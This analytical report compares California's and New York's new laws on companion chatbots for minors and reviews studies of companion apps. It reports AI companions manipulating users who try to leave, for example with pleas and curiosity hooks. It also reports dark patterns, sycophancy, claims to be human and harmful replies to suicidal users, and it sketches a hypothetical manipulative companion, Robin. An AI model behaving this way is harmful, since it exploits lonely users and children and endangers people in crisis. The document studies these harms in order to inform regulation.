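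An operator can either determine each user's age or give all users the protections for children, according to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026). An operator that determines age starts with the signal that phones and app stores must send under another California law. Whoever sets up the device enters an age, and the app learns only whether the user is under 13, 13 to 15, 16 or 17, or an adult.

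That signal may be missing when someone opens the chatbot in a web browser. The operator must then have reasonably determined that the user is not a minor, which is the standard in California's 2024 social media law. Eichen and Leong report that the attorney general's proposed regulations under that law would let operators rely on facial age estimates, government identification, and cryptographic methods that reveal only whether someone is a minor, but not on the user's own word.

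The 15-year-old who signed up as 21 would find this harder to get around than SB 243. If her mother entered the girl's real age on the phone, the app would receive a signal that she is between 13 and 15, even if she typed a false birth year in the app. If the girl set up the phone herself and gave a false age there too, the signal would wrongly identify her as an adult, and the operator could normally rely on it.

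Operators that don't check ages have to apply the limits for children to adults as well, and can't lift the default settings until they actually know that a user is not a child. A retired man who talks to his companion for three hours every evening would exceed a daily limit of two hours. Companies with mostly adult customers will probably check ages.

A company can also exclude children. It then has to check ages and publicly describe how it does so, but most of the law's other duties don't apply. For an app that sells romantic companions, this is probably the cheapest option.

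### Risk assessments and default settings

From 1 July 2027, an operator that lets children use its chatbots must assess the risks to them before it releases a new or substantially modified one. The assessment covers foreseeable physical and financial harm, severe psychological harm, serious intrusions on privacy and unlawful discrimination. The operator must then take and document measures that reasonably reduce those risks.

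A company that tests its companion only on public benchmarks made up of short conversations could miss that it becomes possessive after three months. Adam's Law requires a company that used only public benchmarks to justify that choice, but doesn't require it to test the companion over long relationships.

The law also sets four defaults for children, which only a parent can change:

- The chatbot does not use earlier conversations in later ones.
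- The app sends no push notifications.
- A continuous session lasts at most one hour.
- The child can chat for at most two hours a day, counting all of the operator's companion chatbots together.

Linky sends dozens of notifications a day, and it would have to stop sending them to children in California. Rules that cover only conversation would not reach these notifications. The time limits are also much stricter than SB 243's reminder, which first appears after three hours and lets the child continue. But a child who has used up two hours on one company's app can switch to another company's app.

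The memory rule is looser for 16- and 17-year-olds. They can reopen a stored conversation as long as the operator doesn't use it to build a lasting profile of them. Operators also appear free to turn memory on by default for this age group if they have effective controls against its risks. For example, those controls could stop the chatbot from returning to a teenager's earlier messages about self-harm.

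Children whose parents never link an account keep the default settings. Operators must promote the parental tools, which include an option to block all access for a child under 16. By January 2028, they must also test whether children and parents can find and use the safety features.

### Fourteen behaviors on California's list

Operators must take reasonable measures to prevent fourteen kinds of chatbot behavior toward children. Eight concern the relationship itself:

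- discouraging breaks or suggesting that the child needs to return frequently;
- claiming to be sentient, conscious, capable of emotion or human;
- presenting gifts or purchases as necessary to maintain the relationship;
- expressing or simulating romantic interest in the child;
- claiming to understand the child because of a special relationship;
- encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support;
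- praising or flattering the child excessively for the context;
- encouraging the child to get around parental controls or hide their use.

The other six are encouraging self-harm, drug or alcohol use, disordered eating or harm to others; trying to diagnose or treat the child; engaging in obscene or sexual abuse material; depicting someone in such material; discouraging the child from telling a suitable adult about health or safety concerns; and showing ads that break the law's rules.

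Unlike China's ban on virtual partners and relatives, this list clearly covers a "best friend" chatbot that tells a boy nobody else understands him. It would also cover Nomi's "Wait, please don't go!" if the user were a child. But like the rules on praise in other states, it may not cover a chatbot that confirms a boy's false belief that his friends hate him.

The list does not restore the clause on unpredictable rewards that the legislature deleted from SB 243. So Linky's slot-machine games would cause legal trouble mainly if the operator identified a foreseeable harm, such as children spending too much money, in its risk assessment.

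Separate rules bar operators from selling children's data or using it beyond what they need to provide the service, protect safety or comply with the law. Operators also may not use personal information from the chats to target advertisements, but they can still show a labeled advertisement for running shoes to a child who has just expressed interest in them.

### When a child is in danger

Every operator that admits children must refer them to a crisis service when they need one. If it determines that a child poses a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, it must also notify a parent through a linked account, give the child a quick way to connect directly with the 988 line or an equivalent, or do both.

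This lets an operator always choose the crisis line without telling a parent while the danger lasts. China's Measures require the operator to call the guardian in a comparable emergency. California's approach can protect a child whose parents caused the crisis, and an operator doesn't have to notify a parent during the emergency if that would risk serious harm to the child. But even attentive parents could learn about the danger too late.

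If the operator notifies a parent, it must also tell the child. It must keep the relevant conversations for at least three years if it notifies a parent or knows from conversations that a child has seriously harmed themselves. Families who later sue will need those records, because they may have no other evidence of what the chatbot wrote.

### California's audits, penalties and start dates

Independent auditors will check operators' compliance every two years. Operators must send the attorney general a summary of each report and publish a shorter one. The attorney general can obtain the full report for cause, but it stays confidential.

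Companies with annual revenue below $500 million need no audit until 2032. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, the American Innovators Network, a trade group, complained that the bill imposed disproportionate costs on startups. The exemption partly addresses that complaint. It probably also covers most companies that sell only companions, so OpenAI will need an audit years before many apps built around emotional attachment.

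The attorney general and certain local prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. If an operator negligently left notifications on for 1,000 children, it could owe $5 million.

Adam's Law lets children and parents sue over actual harm, but under stricter conditions than SB 243. It sets no minimum award, whereas SB 243 guarantees injured users at least $1,000 per violation. Under Adam's Law, emotional harm must amount to serious emotional distress, and financial harm must exceed $1,000. If a companion persuaded a 13-year-old to spend $200 on virtual gifts to save their relationship, her parents could not use the law to recover the money, although a prosecutor could still act.

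| Date | What changes in California |
|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | Operators must determine ages or protect everyone; SB 243's special rules for minors end |
| 1 July 2027 | Risk assessments, default settings, crisis duties, data limits and the rules on behavior begin |
| 1 January 2028 | Deadline for the attorney general's public complaint system |
| 1 January 2029 | Deadline for the first audits of large operators already on the market |
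| 1 January 2032 | The audit exemption for smaller operators ends |

Adam's Law repeals SB 243's AI notice, break reminders and measures on sexual content for known minors six months before their replacements start. From January to June 2027, an operator that knows a user is 14 will have fewer duties under California's companion laws than it had in 2026. The crisis protocol and the notice for users who might be misled will still apply, as will other laws, including those on child sexual abuse material. The gap looks like a drafting mistake, since the legislature had no obvious reason to suspend protections it wanted to strengthen.

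Industry groups had opposed the bill less strongly than its reach might suggest. In *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots*, a letter about the March version, the California Chamber of Commerce (2026) opposed the bill unless amended, but called it "an important step in the right direction". The Chamber preferred negotiating in the legislature to the ballot initiatives others had proposed. The Senate approved the final text 39 to 0.

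### New York's twelve barred features

New York's law covers far more products than its title suggests. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) applies to any generative AI system with a natural language interface that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses". ChatGPT fits that description even when people don't use it as a companion. Customer service bots and tools for efficiency, research or technical assistance are exempt only if they can't respond on other topics. Systems that a business uses internally are also exempt.

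For minors, the law bars features that do any of the following:

1. suggest that the chatbot is a real or fictional character who is human, alive or feels human emotions;
2. state or imply that it has a personal or professional relationship with the user, or the role of an authority figure;
3. present output as the chatbot's personal opinions or emotional appeals, even if the user asked for them;
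4. engage in flattery or sycophancy;
5. ask unprompted questions about emotions, or comment on the user's emotions beyond a direct response;
6. use information about the user's health, well-being or personal matters that the user gave more than twelve hours earlier or in any previous session;
7. deceive minors about the chatbot's mechanical and non-sentient nature;
8. simulate companionship or deceive minors in some other way that the attorney general identifies by regulation;
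9. encourage or help with suicide, self-harm, disordered eating, substance abuse, or illegal drinking or drug use;
10. encourage secrecy about the chats, self-isolation or avoiding help from professionals or suitable adults;
11. optimize engagement in a way that overrides the chatbot's safety guardrails;
12. produce, describe or facilitate sexually explicit conduct or child sexual abuse material.

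New York's ban on sycophancy would cover the chatbot that agrees with the boy about his friends, but California's list may not. An earlier State Senate version barred flattery only when the chatbot put it above the user's safety, while the final law bars it altogether. The earlier version also barred chatbots from calling themselves "I" or "me", which the final law allows.

The eighth item lets the attorney general respond to new designs without waiting for the legislature. If companies replaced sad goodbyes with a virtual pet that falls ill when the child logs off, the attorney general could add that feature to the list by regulation. But the power covers only features that simulate companionship or a relationship, or that deceive minors, so it would be hard to apply to a plain slot machine.

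### Why New York's age checks reach adults

The law defines a covered minor as someone the operator actually knows to be under 18. Even without that knowledge, an operator may offer the barred features only after using an approved method to determine that the user is not a covered minor. Operators therefore can't avoid the restrictions by remaining ignorant of users' ages, and adults whose ages haven't been checked get the same restricted chatbot as children.

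New York's main business lobby, the Business Council, objected to an earlier version of the bill in its memo *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, arguing that the age checks contradicted the actual-knowledge standard. The two provisions do fit together awkwardly, but the final wording makes their effect fairly clear. According to *New York's AI chatbot law could change how adults use AI, too* (Popular AI, 2026), operators can either remove the features in New York or establish that the people who want them are adults.

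A man in Buffalo with a Replika girlfriend would have to pass an age check to keep the character, because removing the features would end the relationship as he knows it. Someone who uses a general assistant for recipes might face the same check, because the assistant sometimes gives opinions and remembers what its users like.

Until the attorney general writes more detailed rules, operators must offer more than one way to check age. At least one method must either work without government identification or keep the user anonymous to the operator. Operators can take a user's word about age only if the user claims to be a minor, so they could not accept the 15-year-old's false birth year.

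Operators may use the information they collect for an age check only to determine age, and must delete it immediately afterward unless another law requires them to keep it. This requirement addresses much of the privacy objection, though a company or its contractor could still break it. Deletion also makes compliance harder to prove, because an operator can presumably keep a record that a user passed but not the face scan needed to tell whether the check was reliable.

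### "Reasonable measures" and "at any point"

New York defines unsafe features by what they do "at any point" during an interaction. The Future of Privacy Forum finds it uncertain whether an operator breaks the law if its chatbot makes one emotional appeal after 10,000 harmless conversations, according to *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026).

The operator would argue that a rare accident is not one of the chatbot's "design features". The attorney general would reply that the chatbot can generate such appeals because of its design, and that "at any point" allows no error rate. The attorney general's reading is closer to the wording, but a court might hesitate to punish a company for a single sentence that the company had tried hard to prevent.

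In the earlier example, a companion pleads with teenagers in five of 50,000 daily conversations. If each plea counted as a separate violation, New York could fine the operator up to $25,000 for each, or $125,000 a day and about $46 million a year. In California, as in Washington, an operator that had made such pleas rare could cite its tests and filters as evidence that its measures were reasonable.

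New York's rule is easier for outsiders to check. A parent can send a screenshot of the plea to the attorney general's complaint website, but only the attorney general can sue under the law. The bill originally let affected users sue, according to the New York State Senate's *State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Introduces Bill to Protect Minors from AI Chatbots* (2026).

Besides penalties, the attorney general can ask a court to order a company to give up its profits from a violation and to destroy unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on that data. Losing a model would hurt a company like Nomi far more than a few fines would.

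### An encouraging reply and a peanut allergy

Brinsa reports that the Future of Privacy Forum's first example is a chatbot that tells a child, "I'm proud of you for telling me that." A chatbot might say this to a child who has just written that classmates are bullying him. In New York, the sentence could count as flattery. It also suggests a human emotion and perhaps a personal relationship, so it might fall under three of the state's restrictions at once.

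California's rule on praise would probably allow this praise, because it is in proportion to what the child has done. The word "proud" is more of a problem, since operators must try to prevent their chatbots from claiming to be capable of emotion. But one sentence containing the word would not show that the operator's measures were unreasonable, and the law expressly lets chatbots give children suitable information about bullying.

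The safest reply in both states would be something like "Telling someone was a good step, and a school counselor can help." It keeps the encouragement without pretending that the software feels pride. Some children would find it colder, and a child who feels rebuffed may not mention the bullying again. Still, the rewording seems to lose little.

In the second, more troubling example, a child mentions a peanut allergy and returns the next day to ask about a candy bar that contains peanuts. New York's sixth item appears to bar the chatbot from using the earlier message to warn the child. The chatbot could still warn everyone that the bar contains peanuts, or ask whether the child has any allergies, but it would have to recognize the danger without using the earlier message.

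The same wording could do more harm in a crisis. If a girl writes on Monday that she wants to die and on Tuesday asks an ordinary-looking question about medicines, the ban, read literally, prevents the chatbot from connecting the two messages. New York's 2025 law still requires the operator to have a crisis protocol, but Tuesday's question might not trigger it.

California avoids this problem because its definition of persistent memory excludes information needed for the child's safety. New York could adopt the same exception and still bar companions from remembering a child's secrets to seem close.

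New York's law restricts the use of sensitive information about minors' health but does not forbid storing it, although Hochul said at the signing that chatbots would no longer be allowed to "keep" such information. The law also does not define a session. An operator might treat a whole day as one session, but the twelve-hour limit would still apply.

### Whether children would lose tutoring tools

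Tech:NYC, an industry group whose members include Google and Meta, warns that companies may have to restrict tutoring, homework help and coding assistants, according to Brinsa. The Business Council predicted that the earlier version would effectively ban minors from increasingly essential tools.

This is partly true of the homework assistant for 14-year-olds. It can explain algebra without any of the barred features. But calling itself the pupil's tutor may imply a professional relationship or an authority figure's role, and "I think your second draft is better" presents a personal opinion. If it remembers that the pupil was upset last week about failing a test, it may be using a personal matter from a previous session. The first item would probably bar a history lesson in which the chatbot plays Abraham Lincoln.

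The exemption for research and technical assistance may not help, because it does not mention education and does not apply if the assistant can discuss anything else. A company could fix most of these problems by rewriting replies and limiting memory, so it would be an exaggeration to say that tutoring is banned. Pupils are more likely to lose a tutor that adapts to them over a school year. California's memory rule leaves more room for such a tutor, since it exempts information that enables user preferences, including in educational settings.

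Supporters of the New York law, including Common Sense Media in *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), want it to cover general assistants because homework help can turn personal. That fits what Raine's parents say about his use of ChatGPT. A law that exempted any product that helps with homework would not have covered his use.

Assemblymember Alex Bores, a sponsor of the bill, cited Raine's death when defending it against technology and business groups, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*. The Tech Oversight Project (2026), a group that campaigns against large technology companies, praised legislators for refusing to "let Big Tech write the rules". Neither statement addresses the objection about tutors, but both houses passed the bill unanimously.

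### Vagueness and free speech

Gluck told the Associated Press that several of New York's categories are broad or undefined, which makes it unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". American courts can strike down a law that doesn't give people fair notice of what it forbids, and they are stricter when the law affects speech, because people may keep quiet to be safe. The term "flattery" could be challenged on these grounds. The attorney general could define it by regulation, but the law doesn't require this.

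Tech:NYC also raises the First Amendment. Courts have not settled whether it protects a chatbot's replies. Character.AI asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss Garcia's claims on free speech grounds. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway declined to hold, at that early stage, that the chatbot's output was speech, but she allowed the company to rely on its users' right to receive speech. The case settled before an appeals court could review the question, and her ruling does not bind courts in New York or California.

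If chatbot output counts as speech, companies can cite *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association*. In that 2011 case, the US Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors, holding that a state has no general power to decide which ideas children may encounter. New York could answer that it regulates how a product behaves, not which ideas it conveys. That argument is fairly strong for simulated pleas not to leave, which no person chose to express. But it is weak for the ban on personal opinions, which applies even when a student asks what the chatbot thinks of an essay.

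The age checks also affect adults. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that makes pornography sites verify age, even though adults must pass the check too. The decision concerned sexual material that states may keep from children, so it gives New York much less support for making adults prove their age before a chatbot can compliment them.

California's law is less vulnerable to a vagueness challenge, because a company that makes a sensible effort to comply has a defense even if it misjudges what a phrase means. But the law's list of behaviors depends on what the chatbot writes, so it could also face a free speech challenge. The limits on notifications and session length should be easier to defend, because they apply regardless of what the chatbot writes.

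Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) had found no enforcement action, regulation or court decision under the New York law by 30 October. On 4 November, Brinsa still described a court challenge as a possibility. The bill gives 1 January 2027 as the law's start date, but Bot Mutiny could not reconcile this with a news report that gave 1 June. A successful challenge might not end either state's law, because both let a court strike one provision and keep the rest. For example, a court could strike New York's ban on opinions and keep its ban on chatbots encouraging a child's secrecy.

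## What studies show about companion apps, reminders and dependence

Anyone who opened a popular companion app in November 2025 would soon have encountered several behaviors that California and New York have since restricted for minors. Rauh and colleagues tested the five most used apps that focus on simulated relationships, chosen from a list of more than 130 apps. The researcher testing each app returned after 4 hours and again after 25 to see what it had sent. For everything after sign-up, two researchers annotated each recording separately and then compared notes.

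The researchers counted 276 dark patterns, meaning designs that steer users in the company's interest at their own expense, whether intentionally or not. Of these, 87 hid or distorted information, 100 skewed the user's choices, and 89 fitted neither group. Many were attempts to sell something, such as a screen with a large subscribe button and a tiny X for declining. Others used the user's relationship with a character. Linky, Paradot and Replika grade that relationship in levels, and higher levels unlock features such as more "intimacy". Linky and Paradot give in-app currency to users who turn notifications on. Turning off notifications in Linky requires changing at least four settings on two screens.

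The totals are a rough measure, because a tiny X counts as much as a character who begs the user to stay, and the annotators disagreed about 23 cases. The audit also did not measure how these designs affect people. It is most useful as a baseline, because the team recorded the apps before SB 243 took effect. Someone could run the same script in California after July 2027, with a child's account, to see whether the notifications have stopped. They would also need to run it in a state without such a law, because companies constantly change these apps for other reasons.

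### What companions say when users leave

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined 1,200 replies to farewells from six companion apps. The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4o play a user who exchanged four messages with a companion and then said goodbye, 200 times in each app. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies were emotionally manipulative. The share was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, a wellness companion called Flourish, produced no manipulative replies, so a company can build a companion that usually lets users leave without manipulating them.

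Software wrote the user's side of every conversation, although the paper's abstract calls these "real farewells". A companion might plead more or less after months with the same person. The sample is large enough to distinguish an app that pleads half the time from one that rarely does, but not to rule out rare pleading. If an app pleaded in one conversation out of 10,000, an audit of 200 farewells would miss it about 98% of the time. Even Flourish, which had no pleading in the audit, could have a true rate of around 1.5%.

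De Freitas and colleagues then tested whether the replies work. In one experiment, 1,161 American adults chatted for 15 minutes with a companion named Jessie, sent a farewell and received one of six replies at random. They could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes.

| Jessie's reply | Average time stayed | Average messages sent |
|---|---|---|
| A friendly goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
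| "I exist solely for you, remember?" and a plea to stay | 42 seconds | 0.9 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| A complaint that the user is leaving without answering | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Pretending to grab the user by the arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| "before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 seconds | 3.6 |

The last reply, a curiosity hook, increased the time people stayed by about one standard deviation, a large effect. People stayed for reasons other than enjoyment. In three quarters of the 250 conversations the researchers read, all of which included a participant's response to a manipulative reply, the participant repeated that they wanted to leave. Many were polite, and one offered to be back "Maybe after 8:00 pm EST". In another experiment, the hook worked as well after a 5-minute chat as after a 15-minute one.

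Spending an extra minute with a character one has just met is much less serious than losing sleep or becoming dependent. But the experiment shows that these replies change what people do, so banning them would remove an influence on behavior as well as rudeness.

The wording of the ban matters because the most effective reply, the curiosity hook, is also the one people mind least. Another 1,137 adults read one of the exchanges and rated how likely they would be to quit the app on a 100-point scale. The average was 46 after a neutral reply, 70 after "I exist solely for you", and 43 after the curiosity hook. A company that watches its ratings may voluntarily drop the needy replies and keep the hook. Washington's ban on simulated distress would probably not cover the hook, while Hawaii's broader wording would. However, every participant in these experiments was an adult, and most American rules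 on farewells protect only minors.

### Loneliness after a month of conversations

The largest trial so far found that talking to an AI about personal matters made people lonelier. Fréget, Reshef and Senik, in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, asked a random group of French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day for 28 days with an AI tool of their choice, while a control group carried on as usual. The trial's registration, *Generative AI Use and Loneliness*, scheduled it for January and February 2026. Depressive feelings also rose in the AI group, and life satisfaction fell. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, reports that the trial had 12,365 participants and that the AI group ate more meals alone and spent less time with friends and family in person. They still rated the conversations as pleasant. Osmonbekov doesn't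 report how large these changes were.

Random assignment makes it likely that the conversations caused the changes. But the participants talked to an AI because researchers had asked them to, and people who seek out a companion may get more from it. The trial also averaged results across the tools participants chose, so it can't show whether a flattering chatbot affects people differently from a plain one. It is therefore weak evidence for any rule about how a chatbot behaves, though it does weaken companies' claims that their products cure loneliness.

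Smaller and longer studies have had broadly similar results. According to UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, 296 new university students spent two weeks texting a random fellow student, chatting with a supportive AI friend or writing one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted a person became less lonely, and the chatbot did no better than the journal. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026) followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. Lonely people were more likely to turn to chatbots, and doing so may have made them lonelier, according to Hedrih's summary, *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (2026). The study did not assign people to use a chatbot, so something else, such as a divorce or an illness, could explain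 both the use and the loneliness.

Some evidence points the other way. Osmonbekov describes a pilot program in New York in which nearly 1,000 older adults talked to a chatbot and reported less loneliness, but mentions no comparison group. The effect may also depend on the user. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports lower well-being among people with few social contacts who sought emotional support from companions, even though companions might be expected to help these people most.

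### Attachment that grows as enjoyment fades

Someone can depend on a companion without being lonely. Early research on dependence mostly surveyed people who were already attached. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*, a review, describes a survey of 123 Replika users recruited from social media groups for companion chatbots. Users who rated the relationship more highly also showed more signs of dependence, including withdrawal symptoms. But a survey of enthusiasts can't establish whether the product made them dependent.

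Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, came much closer to testing what a rule on chatbot behavior might do. They adjusted the internal activity of a language model to create five versions, whose manner ranged from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship. The warm versions joked, simulated emotions and claimed to have had experiences. The 2,028 British adults in the study each talked to one randomly assigned version for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks.

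On 100-point scales, people with the relationship-seeking versions felt about 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and were about 6 points keener to seek AI companionship in future, than people with the relationship-avoiding ones. The relationship-seeking versions' advantage in engagement fell from 11 points in the first conversation to 4 in the twentieth. Overall, 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. Kirk and colleagues regard this pattern as a sign that dependency may be forming, though it is not a diagnosis. About one more person showed the pattern for every 23 who got a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, or for every 11 when the conversations were also about personal matters.

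A month of using a warm AI had no measurable effect on people's emotional or social health. If these results carry over to real companion apps, a rule that made them less warm would slightly weaken users' attachment but neither improve nor harm their health, at least within a month.

Participants also became most attached to the moderately warm version, and the warmest one put them off. Laws against "excessive" praise may therefore remove behavior that users already dislike while still allowing the moderate warmth that attracts them more. Letting the model use earlier conversations made little difference to attachment, although participants clearly noticed when it did. The limits on memory in California and New York may still protect children's privacy, but this trial gives little reason to expect that they will prevent dependence. Children may react differently from adults, though, and so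 may people who have shared years of memories with a character.

People who use dedicated companions may also be more attached than participants in a four-week trial. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites research in which Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member, while ChatGPT users ranked the assistant below every human relationship. One user quoted in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) told her romantic companion, Alaric, that she felt "really guilty" for not spending more time with it. She had also credited it with helping to keep her alive, and it had encouraged her to see a doctor if her health got worse. A law would have to consider both the guilt and the support to reflect her experience.

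### Do AI notices reduce attachment?

The most common legal duty is to tell people they are talking to an AI, on the assumption that this benefits them. *CompanionSim* (2026) tested something close to this by having people rate simulated chatbots. When a chatbot described itself as an AI, participants liked it less and had less cognitive trust in it, meaning confidence in its competence. The paper does not list a reduction in affective trust, the emotional kind closest to attachment. Rating an unfamiliar chatbot is also very different from seeing a notice above a conversation with a companion of two years. The result is better evidence that notices make people more careful about a chatbot's advice than that they keep people from growing fond of it.

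Knowing how a companion works does not necessarily stop people from seeing it as someone. For *A Life of Its Own*, Feng, Xiao and Shen (2026) interviewed ten women who had built or modified their own companions, nine of whom described them as romantic partners. Some had set timers that woke the software so that it could message them. They knew this, but still felt that the companion had decided to write. These women would have learned nothing new from a pop-up reminding them that their companion was software. But the group was small and chosen for having lasting relationships with their companions, so their experience is weak evidence about first-time users who aren't sure what is replying.

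Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo go further, arguing in a February 2026 opinion paper that repeated reminders could do harm. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarizes their argument. They cite evidence that people confide in chatbots because software won't judge them or gossip. Confiding usually deepens attachment, so reminding users that no human is listening could strengthen their bond with the chatbot. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025), a study that followed users over time, supports one step of this argument, finding that disclosure to companions can heighten dependence.

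Their second argument is that reminders may cause distress. Some users feel supported by a companion but sad that it isn't human, and a reminder may make an isolated person feel more alone. Campos-Castillo fears that, in the worst case, it could encourage thoughts of leaving this reality to join the chatbot. A young person who died by suicide had expressed such a wish in a final message.

There is good reason to doubt, as Laestadius and Campos-Castillo do, that reminders prevent attachment in people who know they are talking to an AI. Their claim that reminders can make such people worse off is plausible but remains a hypothesis, and the final message does not show that a reminder contributed to the death. They don't want to abolish reminders, but they want research on when to send them, when to pause them and, as Michigan State University (2026) adds, how to phrase them.

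If Laestadius and Campos-Castillo are right, some of the rules require reminders at the wrong times. China's extra notice for dependent users and the European Commission's periodic reminders target the people they worry about most. New York requires a notice every three hours, even if the user has just mentioned suicide. An operator could test this by randomly varying how often adults see the notice, within legal limits, and measuring their loneliness and time in the app over several months.

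### Breaks that come too late

Break reminders are based on the assumption that long sessions are the problem. Neither the French trial nor Kirk and colleagues tested such reminders, but the British results raise a doubt about their timing. Attachment grew in people who talked for at most ten minutes a day. They would not have reached China's two-hour reminder, the three-hour reminder that SB 243 requires for minors, or the two-hour daily limit in Adam's Law.

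The reminders may still be useful. Someone who talks until four in the morning may need one for the sake of sleep, whatever its effect on attachment. *How AI Companionship Develops* also found that companionship may deepen simply through sustained interaction, even when people reveal little about themselves, which supports limiting total use. But the experiments by De Freitas and colleagues suggest that if a teenager follows a reminder and says goodbye, the character may keep them talking by replying that it has one more thing to say. A trial of break reminders should therefore test them together with a ban on such replies and record whether people return to the app ten minutes later.

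### When a user talks about suicide

Companion apps did badly in a test of crisis responses. For *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026) ran 960 simulated conversations of 20 turns each with Character.AI, Replika and four general assistants. A language model played six people, from a teenage girl to an elderly widow, who either had suicidal thoughts or were planning suicide. Another model, GPT-5.4, labeled every reply for harmful behavior, such as confirming hopeless beliefs, taking the place of professional care or giving information about suicide methods.

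At least five instances of harmful behavior occurred in 76.7% of conversations with Replika and in 85% to 92.5% of those with three Character.AI characters, the worst of which presented itself as a therapist. Among the general assistants, the rate was 82.5% for Grok 4.3, 35.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 16.7% for GPT-5.5 and 10% for Claude Sonnet 5. Coverage of crisis referrals, the one thing nearly every crisis law requires, was 5.4% for the companion apps and 82.9% for the general assistants.

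Laws that define companions by their purpose may not cover Grok, a general assistant, even though it was about as harmful as the companion apps. When the simulated user was planning suicide, all of Grok's conversations reached the threshold of five. Grok recognized the danger in 85% of conversations, so its main failure was in what it did after detection. A measure of how often a company's software detects a crisis would make such a product look safe.

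The companion apps behaved more harmfully as the danger to the user grew. Replika averaged 6 instances of harmful behavior per conversation when the user had suicidal thoughts and 18 when the user had a suicide plan. GPT-5.5 did better when the user had a plan. These results support laws such as Oregon's and Georgia's, which require more than a single referral when a crisis continues. *When Chatbots Accommodate*, which examined longer conversations with vulnerable people, found that Replika typically asked questions and stayed present, while GPT-4.1 tended to give advice. Replika's approach may comfort a lonely user, but someone with a suicide plan needs outside help.

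The exact percentages may be unreliable. Six experts reviewed the definitions of harmful behavior but did not check GPT-5.4's labels against the conversations, and GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, was grading one of OpenAI's own products. The simulated users came from Singapore and sometimes wrote in Singlish, the local variety of English, which some chatbots may handle poorly. Still, modest labeling errors could hardly explain such a wide gap in referrals.

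### Checks on compliance

Liao and colleagues tested the products between May and July 2026, when the crisis rules in New York and California were already in force. They nevertheless write that no mandatory safety standards exist specifically for companion chatbots, and they did not test for compliance with either law. The low referral rate would justify questions from New York's attorney general, but it doesn't prove a violation. Both laws require operators to maintain a protocol, and a company might treat users in Singapore differently from users in New York. To check compliance, a tester would have to use accounts in each state, record anything the app displays outside the chat, and compare the results with the protocol that California requires operators to publish.

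Disclosure is much easier to check. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes how one company reviewed its own chatbot feature against Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act. The company found that the feature had a name alluding to a well-known chatbot, a familiar AI icon and an opening message warning that AI can make mistakes. It concluded that it already complied, and the review and paperwork took about two hours. The company was judging itself, before the European Commission published its guidelines, and the product wasn't a companion. Still, the case suggests that legislators find the duty attractive because honest companies can meet it with very little effort.

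The closest thing to an independent check of companion apps in Europe is Rauh and colleagues' reading of the privacy policies of the five apps they studied. Linky and Nomi claimed the right to use data for "any purpose", which the researchers consider a breach of the GDPR. HiWaifu and Paradot didn't make clear their legal grounds for some uses of data. A regulator could pursue these points from the published documents alone, as Italy's did with parts of its case against Replika. In China, newspaper reporters have done some of the checking.

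Some behavior will escape all of these methods. Feng and colleagues also read the code of twelve open-source projects, including four companions and four assistants. The companions more often stored the model's guesses about the user and treated the relationship itself as a reason to send a message. In some projects, the code enforced a user's request to be left alone, while in others the request only became an instruction that the model might not follow. A regulator can't see this difference in the conversation, so it has to ask for the code to find out whether a companion will respect such a request.

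## One companion app under each set of rules

Halfmoon is a hypothetical companion app with one character, Robin. Robin insists that it is a real person with feelings, agrees with whatever users believe, and offers to be their boyfriend or girlfriend and to take part in sexually explicit scenes. When a user says goodbye, Robin writes, "Everyone leaves. I thought you were different." A few hours later, the app sends a notification saying that Robin can't stop thinking about them and offering a prize of unpredictable size for coming back. If a user seems to be losing interest, Robin brings up a secret the user once told it. If a user mentions suicide, Robin promises to stay with them but doesn't give a hotline number.

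Halfmoon has two users, a boy of 15 who gave his real age when he signed up and a woman of 35. The company behind the app is small, runs Robin on another firm's language model, and built all seven behaviors on purpose.

### The law in December 2026 and in 2027

In the tables below, "banned" means the company must remove the behavior. "Limited" means the company could keep a milder version, or the behavior is illegal only under further conditions, such as proof of harm. "Disclosure only" means the company must notify users but can keep the behavior unchanged. The first table covers the rules in force in December 2026 and leaves out general privacy, consumer and criminal law.

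| Behavior | User | China (Interim Measures) | California (SB 243) | New York (2025 law) | EU (AI Act) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims to be human | 15 | Disclosure only, Art. 18 | Disclosure only, §22602(c)(1) | Disclosure only, §1702 | Disclosure only, Art. 50(1) |
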